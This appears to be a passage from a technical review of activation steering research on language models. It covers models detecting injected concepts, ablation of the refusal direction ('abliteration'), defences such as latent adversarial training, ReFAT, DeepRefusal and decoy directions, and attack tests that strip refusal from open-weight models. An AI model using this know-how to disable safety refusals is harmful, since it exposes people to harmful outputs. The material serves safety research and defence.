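where w is the preferred answer, l the rejected one, p the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference copy.

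To find out which part of this matters, Macar and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs.

| Model or training method | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Official checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference copy | +12.8 |
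| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |

The ability seems to require a contrast between a better and a worse answer, since good answers alone did not produce it. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, as the difference was still 11.5 points without any safety data and 8.3 points with pairs about code alone. It is not obvious why preferences about code should help a model notice changes to its activations, and Macar and colleagues say they did not identify the mechanism behind the shift.

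The negative values can arise because injection can make answers incoherent. The grader counts incoherent answers as failures to detect, which lowers the detection rate but rarely the false-alarm rate. The effect of DPO depends on its settings, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed it in OLMo. In the Gemma base model, the best setting gave a difference of only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's instruction-tuned version, so other parts of Google's post-training probably contribute.

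### Ruling out a general push towards "Yes"

An added vector might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested for this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing a question about injected thoughts with control questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "Yes" on the control questions accounted for the entire shift on the question about injection, so a rise in "Yes" answers from that model is not evidence that it detected the injection.

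Gemma3-27B seems to be different. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered with the difference between their vectors, first A − B and then B − A. Both triggered a report in 23.3% of pairs, but at most one should have if only the push along a single "Yes" direction mattered. They also removed the internal units that most strongly promote "Yes", which made no meaningful difference to detection.

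*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether a model that makes an accurate report of this kind represents its own state or only detects something irregular and reports that. Either would be enough to trigger compensation, because a model doesn't need to understand an edit to counteract it. Compensation would be more limited if the model were sensitive to only some edits.

### The circuit behind the report

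Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma using transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but decompose the computation of an MLP layer into many learned units called features. Their account of the circuit is as follows:

1. The experimenter adds a concept vector at layer 37 of 62.
2. In the next few layers, features that the team calls evidence carriers become more active, and more so for stronger vectors. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.
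3. The evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of features in layers 45 to 61, called gates. In an undisturbed run the gates are active and promote the answer "No".
4. With the gates suppressed, "No" loses its support and the model can answer "Yes".

The team reset the gates to their undisturbed values while the vector was still present, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers was necessary on its own, so the evidence for a disturbance seems to be spread over many weak signals.

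In the base model, the main gate still responds to an injection, but much less than in the post-trained model. Post-training may therefore have strengthened a response that had started to form in pretraining, although the paper's abstract describes the circuit as absent from the base model.

This circuit does part of what active compensation would require, because it responds to vectors in many directions. But its known output is the model's answer to a question about the disturbance. The experiments don't test whether the circuit also reduces the vector's other effects, and some of the answers suggest that a vector can influence what the model writes without being detected. For example, after an injection of "mirrors", Gemma denied detecting a thought, then wrote about the limits of self-perception.

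### Why removing refusal increases detection

Post-training also seems to stop the model from reporting some injections that the circuit responds to. At strength 2, the instruction-tuned Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. After the team ablated the refusal direction, the model detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

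The proposed explanation is that assistants learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial depends on the same direction as refusal. Ablating that direction makes the model less likely to answer "no". The gates still respond to injections in the ablated model, so the ablation doesn't work by disabling them.

A greater tendency to say "yes" could account for much of the result. The rise from 10.8% to 63.8% multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 15. The same increase in odds would raise a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to about 7%, close to the observed 7.3%. The measured false-alarm rate before ablation was 0.0%, but a true rate of 0.5% would be easy to miss without many control trials. If so, the ablation makes the model report more of the evidence it already had, which fits the team's view that the ability is hidden by default.

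Macar and colleagues fine-tuned five models on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer claims some functional counterpart of an inner state and the rejected one denies it. This improved discrimination in all five models at strength 2. Training on emotional language without such claims mostly produced false alarms. The effect of ablating refusal varied more between models. The peak gain was 58.2 points in Gemma but 14.6 in OLMo-3.1-32B, where the average gain at strength 2 was negligible.

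### Detection without resistance

If models can learn to report steering, they might also learn to resist it. Rivera and Africa (2025) tested this in *Steering Awareness* by fine-tuning seven instruction-tuned models to detect injected concepts. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that they could switch off to recover the original model. In half of the detection examples, a concept vector was injected and the model had to name the concept. The rest contained random noise, no injection, or a vector for a different concept from the one in the prompt. They added an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' general abilities.

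The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, went from detecting 7.9% of unfamiliar concepts to detecting 95.5%, with no false alarms. Rivera and Africa then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. In the table, "before" means the instruction-tuned model with the adapter off, not a base model.

| Model | Injections detected, before → after | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after |
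| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

In every model, steering succeeded more often after training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Rivera and Africa offer an explanation based on how detection works in Gemma 2 9B. Over the layers after the injection, the effects of different concept vectors turn towards one shared direction, which the model uses to report the injection. The model doesn't seem to use this signal to cancel the vector's influence on its answer. Training gave the models no reason to learn this, since it rewarded them for reporting an injection but never for answering correctly despite one.

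The trained detector also generalises poorly. In Gemma, it detected 91% of vectors derived with logistic regression, which lie close to the training vectors. It detected only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis and no random vectors, although all the vectors had the same length. A general defence would have to respond to disturbances that differ from those in training.

The increase in steering success is harder to interpret than the lack of resistance. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as the targeted wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent. If both versions gave the targeted wrong answer in 40% of their coherent responses, but only 45% of the untrained model's responses were coherent, the untrained model would score 18% and the trained one 40%, even though they were equally susceptible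 when coherent. The reported rates average six strengths from 4 to 32, so separate results for the weaker ones would show how much this matters.

Fine-tuning also harmed some of the models. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. Gemma also had the largest rise in steering success. A model that has lost some of its factual knowledge has a weaker preference for the right answer, so a steering vector has less to overcome. Repeating the steering test with the adapter at 90% strength could partly separate the effect of this damage from the other effects of training, because at that strength Gemma still detected every injection but recovered some of its mathematical ability. The team also computed new steering vectors for each version of a model, so the trained versions may have received more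 effective ones.

**Weaker refusals.** The same problem affects a second test, in which the team steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests.

| Steering strength | Complied before detection training | Complied after detection training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Detection training made the steered model less safe, but the test can't show that it made steering itself more effective. Without any steering, the training had already raised compliance from 1% to 23%. Steering at full strength then added 18 percentage points in the untrained model and 32 in the trained one, but it multiplied the odds of compliance by about 23 in the untrained model and by about 4 in the trained one. Which model appears more susceptible therefore depends on the measure. The 23-fold increase is a very rough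 estimate, because the untrained model gave only one compliant answer without steering.

A better control would be an adapter of the same size, trained for as long on a task unrelated to steering. If it raised steering success by a similar amount, fine-tuning in general would explain the increase. The results already show that a model can report steering very accurately without resisting it, but they don't show that learning to detect steering makes a model easier to steer.

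### Steerability at different stages of training

Steerability begins to develop well before post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed Pythia-1.4B through pretraining. The experimenters used a classifier to read an answer from the model's activations. When this answer differed from the model's output, they pushed the activation towards the classifier's answer. This corrected 1.9% of errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. A push of the same length in a wrong direction corrected only 7.7% at the end. The later model was easier to steer towards information it represented but did not use. The classifier may also have become more accurate, which would account for some of the rise.

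Post-training can build on directions that already exist. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), DPO increased how often a model followed the text it was given, from 46.7% to 75.9% of 137 questions. Steering the starting model without any training raised the rate to 58.4%, an increase 40% as large as DPO's. For this behaviour, DPO worked partly by strengthening a direction the model already had.

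Refusal stays easy to steer after post-training. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) compared Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two assistants that different developers built from the same base model. It measured the share of prompts on which a vector could switch the model from refusing to complying, or the reverse, at one or more of the tested strengths. Across vectors from seven datasets, the average share over both directions ranged from 73 to 99% for Tülu and from 67 to 96% for Llama.

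Tülu scored higher with every vector, including those from datasets outside its own training data, so the post-training recipe may affect steerability. However, the score counts a flipped prompt the same whether the flip took weak or strong steering, so the models could differ greatly in how much they counteract the vector without the score reflecting it. Bodin and colleagues also didn't steer the base model.

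*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compared more training stages of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3. The method trains an adapter that changes the model's weights instead of adding a fixed vector. The adapter learns from contrasting prompts ("You are honest", "You are dishonest"), and turning it up or down should change the model's answers to moral dilemmas in opposite directions. The score rewards changes in the intended direction and penalises wrong or irrelevant ones.

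| Training branch | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct (chat and safety) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think (reasoning) | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The base model scored 0.0. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters that block the steered behaviour near the output, whereas training on reasoning keeps the model steerable. But scores with this method typically vary by 5 to 7 points from one random start to another, about as much as the largest difference in the table. The method also barely worked on OLMo-3, though it scored 31.2 on the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. And the base model may have scored zero because it doesn't follow the instructions that define honesty and dishonesty, not because it resists steering. The pattern justifies a larger test, but it is weak evidence for Clark's explanation.

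*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer reduction in the effect of steering. A refusal vector applied to a model during DPO later had less effect on that model than on models trained without it. Recomputing the vector from the trained model made this loss of effect smaller but didn't eliminate it, so some of the apparent resistance came from using an outdated direction. The rest looks like trained robustness. The paper suggests that the model may have found a way around the intervention because the training data taught the opposite of what the vector amplified. Ordinary post-training doesn't include such a vector, so this result isn't evidence that assistants in general become resistant to steering.

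These studies suggest that post-training strengthens the behaviours researchers try to disturb, and that preference training can enable a model to report a disturbance. None of them shows that ordinary post-training makes a model's later layers counteract an edit more strongly. Testing that would require steering every checkpoint of one model family with a vector computed from that checkpoint, at a strength matched to the size of its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) has already tested a range of steering strengths on base, supervised, DPO and reasoning versions of OLMo-3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so comparing these stages is practical.

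The experiment should steer a behaviour that the base model already has, such as continuing a passage on the same topic, and that is similarly strong at every training stage before steering. The experimenter would first give every checkpoint the same text and measure how much of the steering vector's effect later layers cancel. The experimenter would then let the models write freely to see whether post-training adds the habit of stopping and starting again.

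## Fine-tuning experiments that rebuild or protect a behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, the model's weights stayed fixed after researchers edited it, so any compensation had to happen within a forward pass (one run through the model's layers, which produces one token) or through the text the model had already written. Fine-tuning can also offset an edit, by changing the weights over hundreds or thousands of training steps. The model doesn't have to detect the edit for this to happen, because training adjusts the weights to reproduce the behaviour in the training data, starting from the edited weights. This compensation can be accidental, or a developer can train for it.

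### Refusal that returns after ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning can rebuild a behaviour by accident. They removed all or part of the refusal direction from the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the edited models on general-purpose data. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in one setup and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the other. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them.

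They measured how much of the edit's effect survived:

P = (R_original − R_tuned) / (R_original − R_edited),

where R is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses. A score of 1 means that the edit still has its full effect, and 0 means that refusal is back at its original rate. Llama-3.2-3B refused 97% of the requests before the edit, 8% after it and 63% after SFT, so

P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38.

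SFT had therefore undone 62% of the edit's effect in this model.

| Model | Refusal, original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF | P, SFT | P, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
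| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |

On average, SFT undid 69% of the edit's effect and RLHF undid 2%. The team also ran the same SFT on unedited models, and their average refusal rate rose only from 90% to 94%. But SOLAR's rose from 60% to 79%, so its apparently complete recovery is partly due to a general increase in refusal. The refusal rates of the edited and unedited versions of SOLAR differed by 56 percentage points before SFT and by 17 after it, so about 30% of the edit's effect remained. By the same comparison, an average of about 38% of the effect remained across all five models, rather than the 31% implied by the 69% average.

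Only about 0.1% of the SFT examples (roughly 260 of 262,144) were refusals, yet they restored much of the behaviour. The edited models had probably kept most of what they needed to refuse, such as the ability to recognise a harmful request, so training had little left to restore.

The difference between 69% and 2% doesn't show that RLHF disturbs embedded edits less than SFT does. The two setups used different datasets, and SFT ran for more than twice as many steps at ten times the learning rate. SFT also gave the model finished refusals to copy, whereas RLHF could reinforce a refusal only if the model wrote one, and the edited models refused just 6% of harmful requests on average. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method.

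They conclude that an edit's effect fades to the extent that training works against it. A second edit, which made answers shorter, partly supports this. The SFT data contained little that opposed short answers, and on average 73% of the edit's effect survived. All of it survived in the three Llama models, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, so opposing examples can't be the only cause of fading. The team also didn't test the explanation directly by varying the share of refusals in the data.

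**Whether fine-tuning reversed the edit.** Fine-tuning put back almost none of the deleted weights, although doing so would have been the simplest way to restore refusal. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction at each stage. Over all 20 runs, fine-tuning restored an average of 0.4% of the lost strength. The figure was about 1% for the refusal edit followed by SFT, and no run exceeded 2%. Fine-tuning did change the weights about three times as much along the steering direction as along random ones, but the new pattern had almost nothing in common with the old one. Their cosine similarity was 0.07 in the runs where the two were directly comparable (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

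An earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concluded that training develops "alternate pathways" around the edit. That is plausible, but measuring weights can't establish it, because a small weight change can restore a whole signal. Suppose a matrix writes along the refusal direction with weights of 100 and 1 on two inputs, and only the second input differs between harmful and harmless requests. The edit sets both weights to 0. If fine-tuning returns the second weight to 1, the entire difference between harmful and harmless requests returns along the old direction. Yet the matrix has regained only 1% of its original strength along that direction, and the cosine similarity between the old and new weight patterns is 0.01.

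Repeating the ablation on the fine-tuned models would show which account is right. If refusal disappeared again, the signal would still be travelling along the old direction, and if it survived, the models would have learned another route. Glass and colleagues expect refusal to survive, but they didn't run this test or trace the route.

### Training against the worst change in activations

Developers can also train for robustness on purpose. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer repeatedly disturbs a model's activations and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

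min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here f is the part of the model before the disturbed layer, g the part after it, θ the weights of both, x the input and y the desired answer. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the change δ in the activations that raises the loss most, without exceeding the size limit ε.
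2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss while that change is in place.

The limit on the size of δ matters because a large enough change could force almost any output. A model could meet this objective by compensating in the strict sense, with later layers cancelling δ or restoring what it removed. It could also make its answer depend less on any one small part of the activation, which would leave less to restore.

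Casper and colleagues used latent adversarial training (LAT) to prevent failures that developers hadn't foreseen, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They expected such failures to be easier to provoke through activations than through inputs, but they say explicitly that resistance to people who edit activations was not their goal. In an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT usually gave a better balance of robustness and normal performance than training against perturbed inputs. In some configurations, though, it made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

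Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, searched for changes to a model's activations that made a harmful answer more likely, rather than any change that raised the loss. They then trained the model to refuse even when these changes were applied. For Llama-3-8B, they combined this with similar training on the input vectors. The success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9% for attacks that append an optimised string of text, and from 48.8% to 6.8% for attacks that supply the start of a compliant answer. All six of their jailbreak tests changed the text, not the activations directly.

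LAT gave weak protection when other researchers removed the refusal direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with LAT and one with adversarial training on the input vectors. They computed each version's refusal direction and ablated it in that version. The original still refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the input-trained version 38.1% and the LAT version 16.9%. Abbas and colleagues describe the LAT version as more vulnerable than the original, but the confidence intervals for those two overlap, so the safer conclusion is that LAT didn't help.

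LAT concentrated the refusal signal, although the researchers had expected it to disperse the signal. They took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much of the variation lay along the two strongest directions. The share was about 54% in the original model, 49% in the input-trained version and 74% in the LAT version. The refusal direction from the LAT version was also the most effective for attacking all three.

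LAT may protect so little here because it trains the model on a different kind of disturbance from the one tested. LAT makes changes of limited size at one or a few layers, so the model can learn to write the missing signal again in later layers. Ablation at every layer removes the rewritten signal too, so a model that had learned this repair could still fail the test. An experimenter could detect the repair by ablating the direction at one layer only and checking whether later layers write more along it than they do in the intact model.

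### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

A more direct defence is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. They had found that successful jailbreak prompts weaken the activation along the refusal direction, and that restoring it to its usual level for harmful requests largely disabled the jailbreaks. Ablation could therefore serve as a cheap imitation of many attacks. In simplified form, their loss is

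L = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction ablated) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request),

where p is how often training removes the direction. The middle term keeps ordinary refusals, and the last one discourages the model from refusing everything. Because the weights change during training, Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every few steps.

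DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), computes the refusal direction once, then removes it at random layers and token positions during training. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful answer, from which the model has to recover. Both teams also trained a control model on the same refusal data without ablation. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered after its own refusal direction was ablated.

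| Model | No extra training | Refusal training only | LAT | Refusal training with ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% (ReFAT) |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | not given | 21.1% (ReFAT) |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | not given | 18.8% (ReFAT) |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 91.0% | 0.2% (DeepRefusal) |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | not given | 36.9% (DeepRefusal) |
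| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | not given | 0.0% (DeepRefusal) |

In every row, training under ablation worked much better than the same kind of refusal training without it. This is trained robustness as defined earlier. The two methods' results aren't comparable. The same untreated Llama-3-8B answered 53.3% of harmful requests in one study and 92.5% in the other, so the edits, prompts or judges must have differed considerably.

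Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction during training, following Yu's team, but the model then answered 75.8% of harmful requests after ablation. They attribute this to unstable estimates of the direction. That explanation is hard to reconcile with ReFAT, which also recomputes the direction but worked on the same model, so some other difference in training must matter.

Xie and colleagues also attacked each trained model with the refusal direction from its original version. For Llama-2-7B after ordinary refusal training, the old direction produced harmful answers to 20.7% of requests, while a direction computed from the trained model produced them for 73.3%. Testing only the old direction would have made ordinary training look highly protective, when it had mostly moved the refusal signal. Llama-2-7B trained with DeepRefusal shows the same pattern, with 0% for the old direction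 and 36.9% for the new one.

**Whether the model rebuilds refusal.** Xie and colleagues describe DeepRefusal as forcing the model to rebuild its refusal mechanism. Their results for different ablation rates hint at what the model learns. The last column of this table is the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that Llama-3-8B refused.

| Probability p in training | Harmful requests answered after ablation | Harmless requests refused |
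| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The method selects layers and tokens at random, each with probability p, and removes the direction only where both are selected. This happens about 9% of the time at p = 0.3 and 25% at p = 0.5. When removal is rare, the model can meet its training objective by writing along the same direction again in a later layer. That would be compensation in the strict sense, but it would fail if the direction were ablated at every layer. When removal is more common, the model may have to use other directions. The sudden improvement between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 fits this account, but it would also fit a gradual gain in strength that crosses the threshold between answering and refusing.

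The directions that carry refusal after the ablation might already carry it in the intact model, which would be redundancy. Or they might become more active when the refusal direction is ablated, as GPT-2's backup heads do when the name-mover heads are ablated. Both would lower the training loss equally. To tell them apart, an experimenter could hold activity along the other directions at its intact level while ablating the refusal direction. If the model still refused, redundancy would be enough to explain its resistance to the ablation.

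In the few examples Yu and colleagues give, both the original Llama-3-8B and its ReFAT version begin in a friendly tone when the direction is ablated. The original goes on to help, while the ReFAT version, after opening with "The not-so-simple question!", refuses and gives its reasons. The edit still changes how the answer opens, so the later layers haven't restored the original computation in full. The refusal could come from other directions, or partly from the model reading its own opening, but a few selected examples aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

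Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, build in redundancy deliberately. They argue that methods like ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect a refusal mechanism against the loss of one direction, when the model should have several mechanisms that each suffice. Their training repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model.
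2. Remove it together with all the directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse without any of them.

Step 2 replaces each activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. This extends directional ablation from one direction to several. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak prompt, the average success rate was 1.6%, and the models still complied with 88.5% of harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models contain several directions that can each cause refusal independently. Redundancy requires such directions, although some of them might still act as backups that become stronger only when others are missing.

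*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a smaller benefit from a similar idea. Its abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) is named after "abliteration", the common term for removing refusal by directional ablation. ART adds an ablation objective to safeguards originally designed to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harm. It lowered the success of ablation, of supplied compliant openings and of the two combined by 10 to 20%. The test was stricter than the others because a request counted as answered if any one of many versions of the edit worked. Like ReFAT, ART rewards refusal under ablation, so it too could produce either redundancy or backups.

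### Spreading the refusal signal

Ablation works well on ordinary chat models partly because one direction carries so much of the refusal signal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that the signal is so concentrated because chat models tend to refuse in one short, formulaic sentence. They wrote longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, and fine-tuned three models on these together with ordinary instructions. They did not ablate the models during this training.

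The next table compares the original and fine-tuned models after ablation. "Distance" is how far apart the average activations are on harmful and harmless prompts. The team used it as evidence that the refusal signal had spread.

| Model | Refusal after ablation, original | Refusal after ablation, longer refusals | Distance after ablation, original | Distance after ablation, longer refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
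| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 83.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 47.5 | 65.0 |

The difference in refusal is large, but the distance between the two averages doesn't explain it well. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that ablation reduced the distance by less in the models trained on longer refusals. In Llama-2-7B, however, the original model had the larger distance after ablation and refused far less often. A better test of spreading would be to remove the strongest direction, then the next, and count the removals needed before refusal fails.

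The scoring may also overstate this method's benefit. The judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe, so an ablated model that wrote the neutral overview and then neither refused nor helped could count as having refused. The baseline was the original chat models, so some of the gain could come from extra safety training of any kind. The refusal-training control in Xie and colleagues' study suggests that this part is small, since ordinary extra training lowered Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers only from 90.4% to 73.3%.

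Ablation also did more damage to the models with longer refusals. It made 1 to 11% of their answers incoherent, while the original models stayed fully coherent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from 26.7 to 49.5. The team takes this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's general abilities. If so, an attacker who removes refusal also loses more of those abilities, even though nothing in the model repairs the refusal.

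More direct evidence that wording matters comes from OLMo-2 1B. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced this model's refusal direction to the training updates for the first token of its refusals. If most refusals begin the same way, the updates point in similar directions and the signal becomes concentrated. Training on varied openings can raise the "stable rank" of the resulting changes and make ablation less effective. Stable rank measures over how many directions a set of changes is spread:

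stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²,

where s₁ is the strength along the strongest direction, s₂ along the next, and so on. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Three equal strengths give 3.

The results for latent adversarial training (LAT) fit this pattern. Stable rank is the inverse of the strongest direction's share of the variance, so the shares that Abbas and colleagues measured give a stable rank of about 1.8 for the LAT version of Llama-2-7B, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for the input-trained version. Their refusal rates after ablation follow the same order, at 16.9%, 20.4% and 38.1%. This supports Labunets's explanation, though three versions of one model are too few to establish a relationship.

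Spreading a behaviour across several directions gives a model redundancy, not compensation. It should also make the model harder to steer along any single direction, which would be a disadvantage for an overseer who wants to correct false refusals with one vector.

### Misleading the search for the direction

Other defences leave the refusal signal largely unchanged but make it harder for attackers to find. Attackers usually estimate the signal from the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the estimate will be wrong if something else also differs strongly between the two groups.

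Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add such a difference on purpose. They take over a few neurons that contribute little to the model and make them write a large, useless signal on harmful requests. For an activation whose component along the refusal direction is a, each neuron adds

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u,

where u is a decoy direction at right angles to refusal, s and β are constants, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, with values between 0 and 1. When a is strongly negative, σ is close to 0 and the neuron adds almost nothing. When a is large and positive, the decoy grows with the square of a.

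Suppose the true difference between harmful and harmless requests is 1 unit along the refusal direction, and the decoys add 5 units at right angles to it. The attacker's estimate is then (1, 5), which points mostly along the decoy direction. If a later layer writes 1 unit purely along the refusal direction, projecting out the estimated direction removes only 1/26 of that unit. About 96% of the refusal signal survives because the edit mostly removes the decoy direction instead.

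In six model families, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded under standard ablation. For Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 85% to 1.8% without any fine-tuning of the original weights. The decoy neurons' response to the refusal signal is not compensation, because they also respond in the intact model and do not replace the signal if someone removes it.

In Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, the signal itself changes form. The method edits the matrices that write the refusal signal so that they write small random vectors, or aliases, in its place. It then adjusts later matrices to read the aliases as the original signal. If W is a later matrix, x its original input and x′ the input with aliases, the method looks for a new matrix W′ such that

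W′x′ ≈ Wx.

Later layers therefore recover the refusal signal, but through a fixed translation that applies whether or not anyone interferes. The attacker sees a smaller difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the refusal direction is harder to estimate.

The results are mixed. Truong uses a refusal score that is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse. Ablation lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. This was a mild test, since even the undefended model kept more than half its score. Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it, which is a large improvement but still negative. The defence also lowered Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has the original weights and can edit those instead. *INSEP*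 (2026) proposes another defence against abliteration, called "refusal-direction inseparability".

Hiding the direction helps only while the attacker's estimate of it is wrong, so Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeatedly removes the estimated direction and computes a new one from the altered model. In the worst case, their defended Llama-3-8B answered 65% of harmful requests, compared with 58% for the best of the training-based defences, which included LAT and ReFAT. Misleading the attacker thus worked nearly as well as changing how the model refuses, but most harmful requests still succeeded under both approaches.

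## Attack tests on open-weight models

Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have had ordinary safety fine-tuning but none of the special defences above. In 2024 this training gave little protection against directional ablation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) tested 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that removing one direction suppressed refusal, while adding it caused refusal. Developers have since changed their architectures and post-training, so newer models might resist it better, possibly because of stronger self-repair.

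### Older and newer releases

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair is two small Qwen models. Young removed refusal from every model with the same search budget and the same limit on side effects. Three or four of the methods were variants of directional ablation, and the last was a broader edit that doesn't depend on estimating a direction. Young then put 972 harmful requests to each model, and an automatic judge labelled the refusals. Forty-four of the requests matched or closely resembled ones in the dataset used to make the edits.

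| Pair | Refused before removal, older → newer | After direction-based removal (average) | After the broader edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77% → 90% | 31% → 42% | 6% → 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88% → 89% | 61% → 66% | 27% → 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83% → 84% | 21% → 58% | 13% → 11% |
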